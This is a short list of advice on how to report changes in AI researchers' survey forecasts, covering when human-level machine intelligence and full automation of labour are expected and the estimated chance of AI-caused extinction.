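- Give the date and the distance. HLMI came 19 years closer on the calendar between 2016 and 2024 and 27 years closer in years remaining, and a headline with only the second figure counts the passing of time as a change of opinion.
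- Use one statistic throughout. A writer who compared the 2016 median of 2057 with a later average would lose four years of the fall.
- Report HLMI and FAOL together. An article that gives only the 2042 leaves out a question on nearly the same subject to which the answer was 2098.
- For worded questions, publish the share for every answer and the number of people who gave one. The missing numbers for 2016 and 2022 are why the test of the intelligence-explosion answers has a p-value of 0.34 on one assumption and 0.02 on another.
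- Put a margin of error on the change itself. Two dates with separate intervals leave readers to guess whether the difference means anything.
- Show more than the median where answers cluster on round numbers. The median chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power from AI doubled from 5% to 10% between 2023 and 2024, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%.
- Set concrete tasks beside the vague milestones, and compare them in proportion to how far away they were.
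- Describe the result as a change in answers, and name the explanations that somebody has checked. "Researchers' forecasts for HLMI moved 13 years earlier" is safe. "Researchers now expect AI to arrive 13 years sooner" assumes that they still mean the same thing by its arrival.
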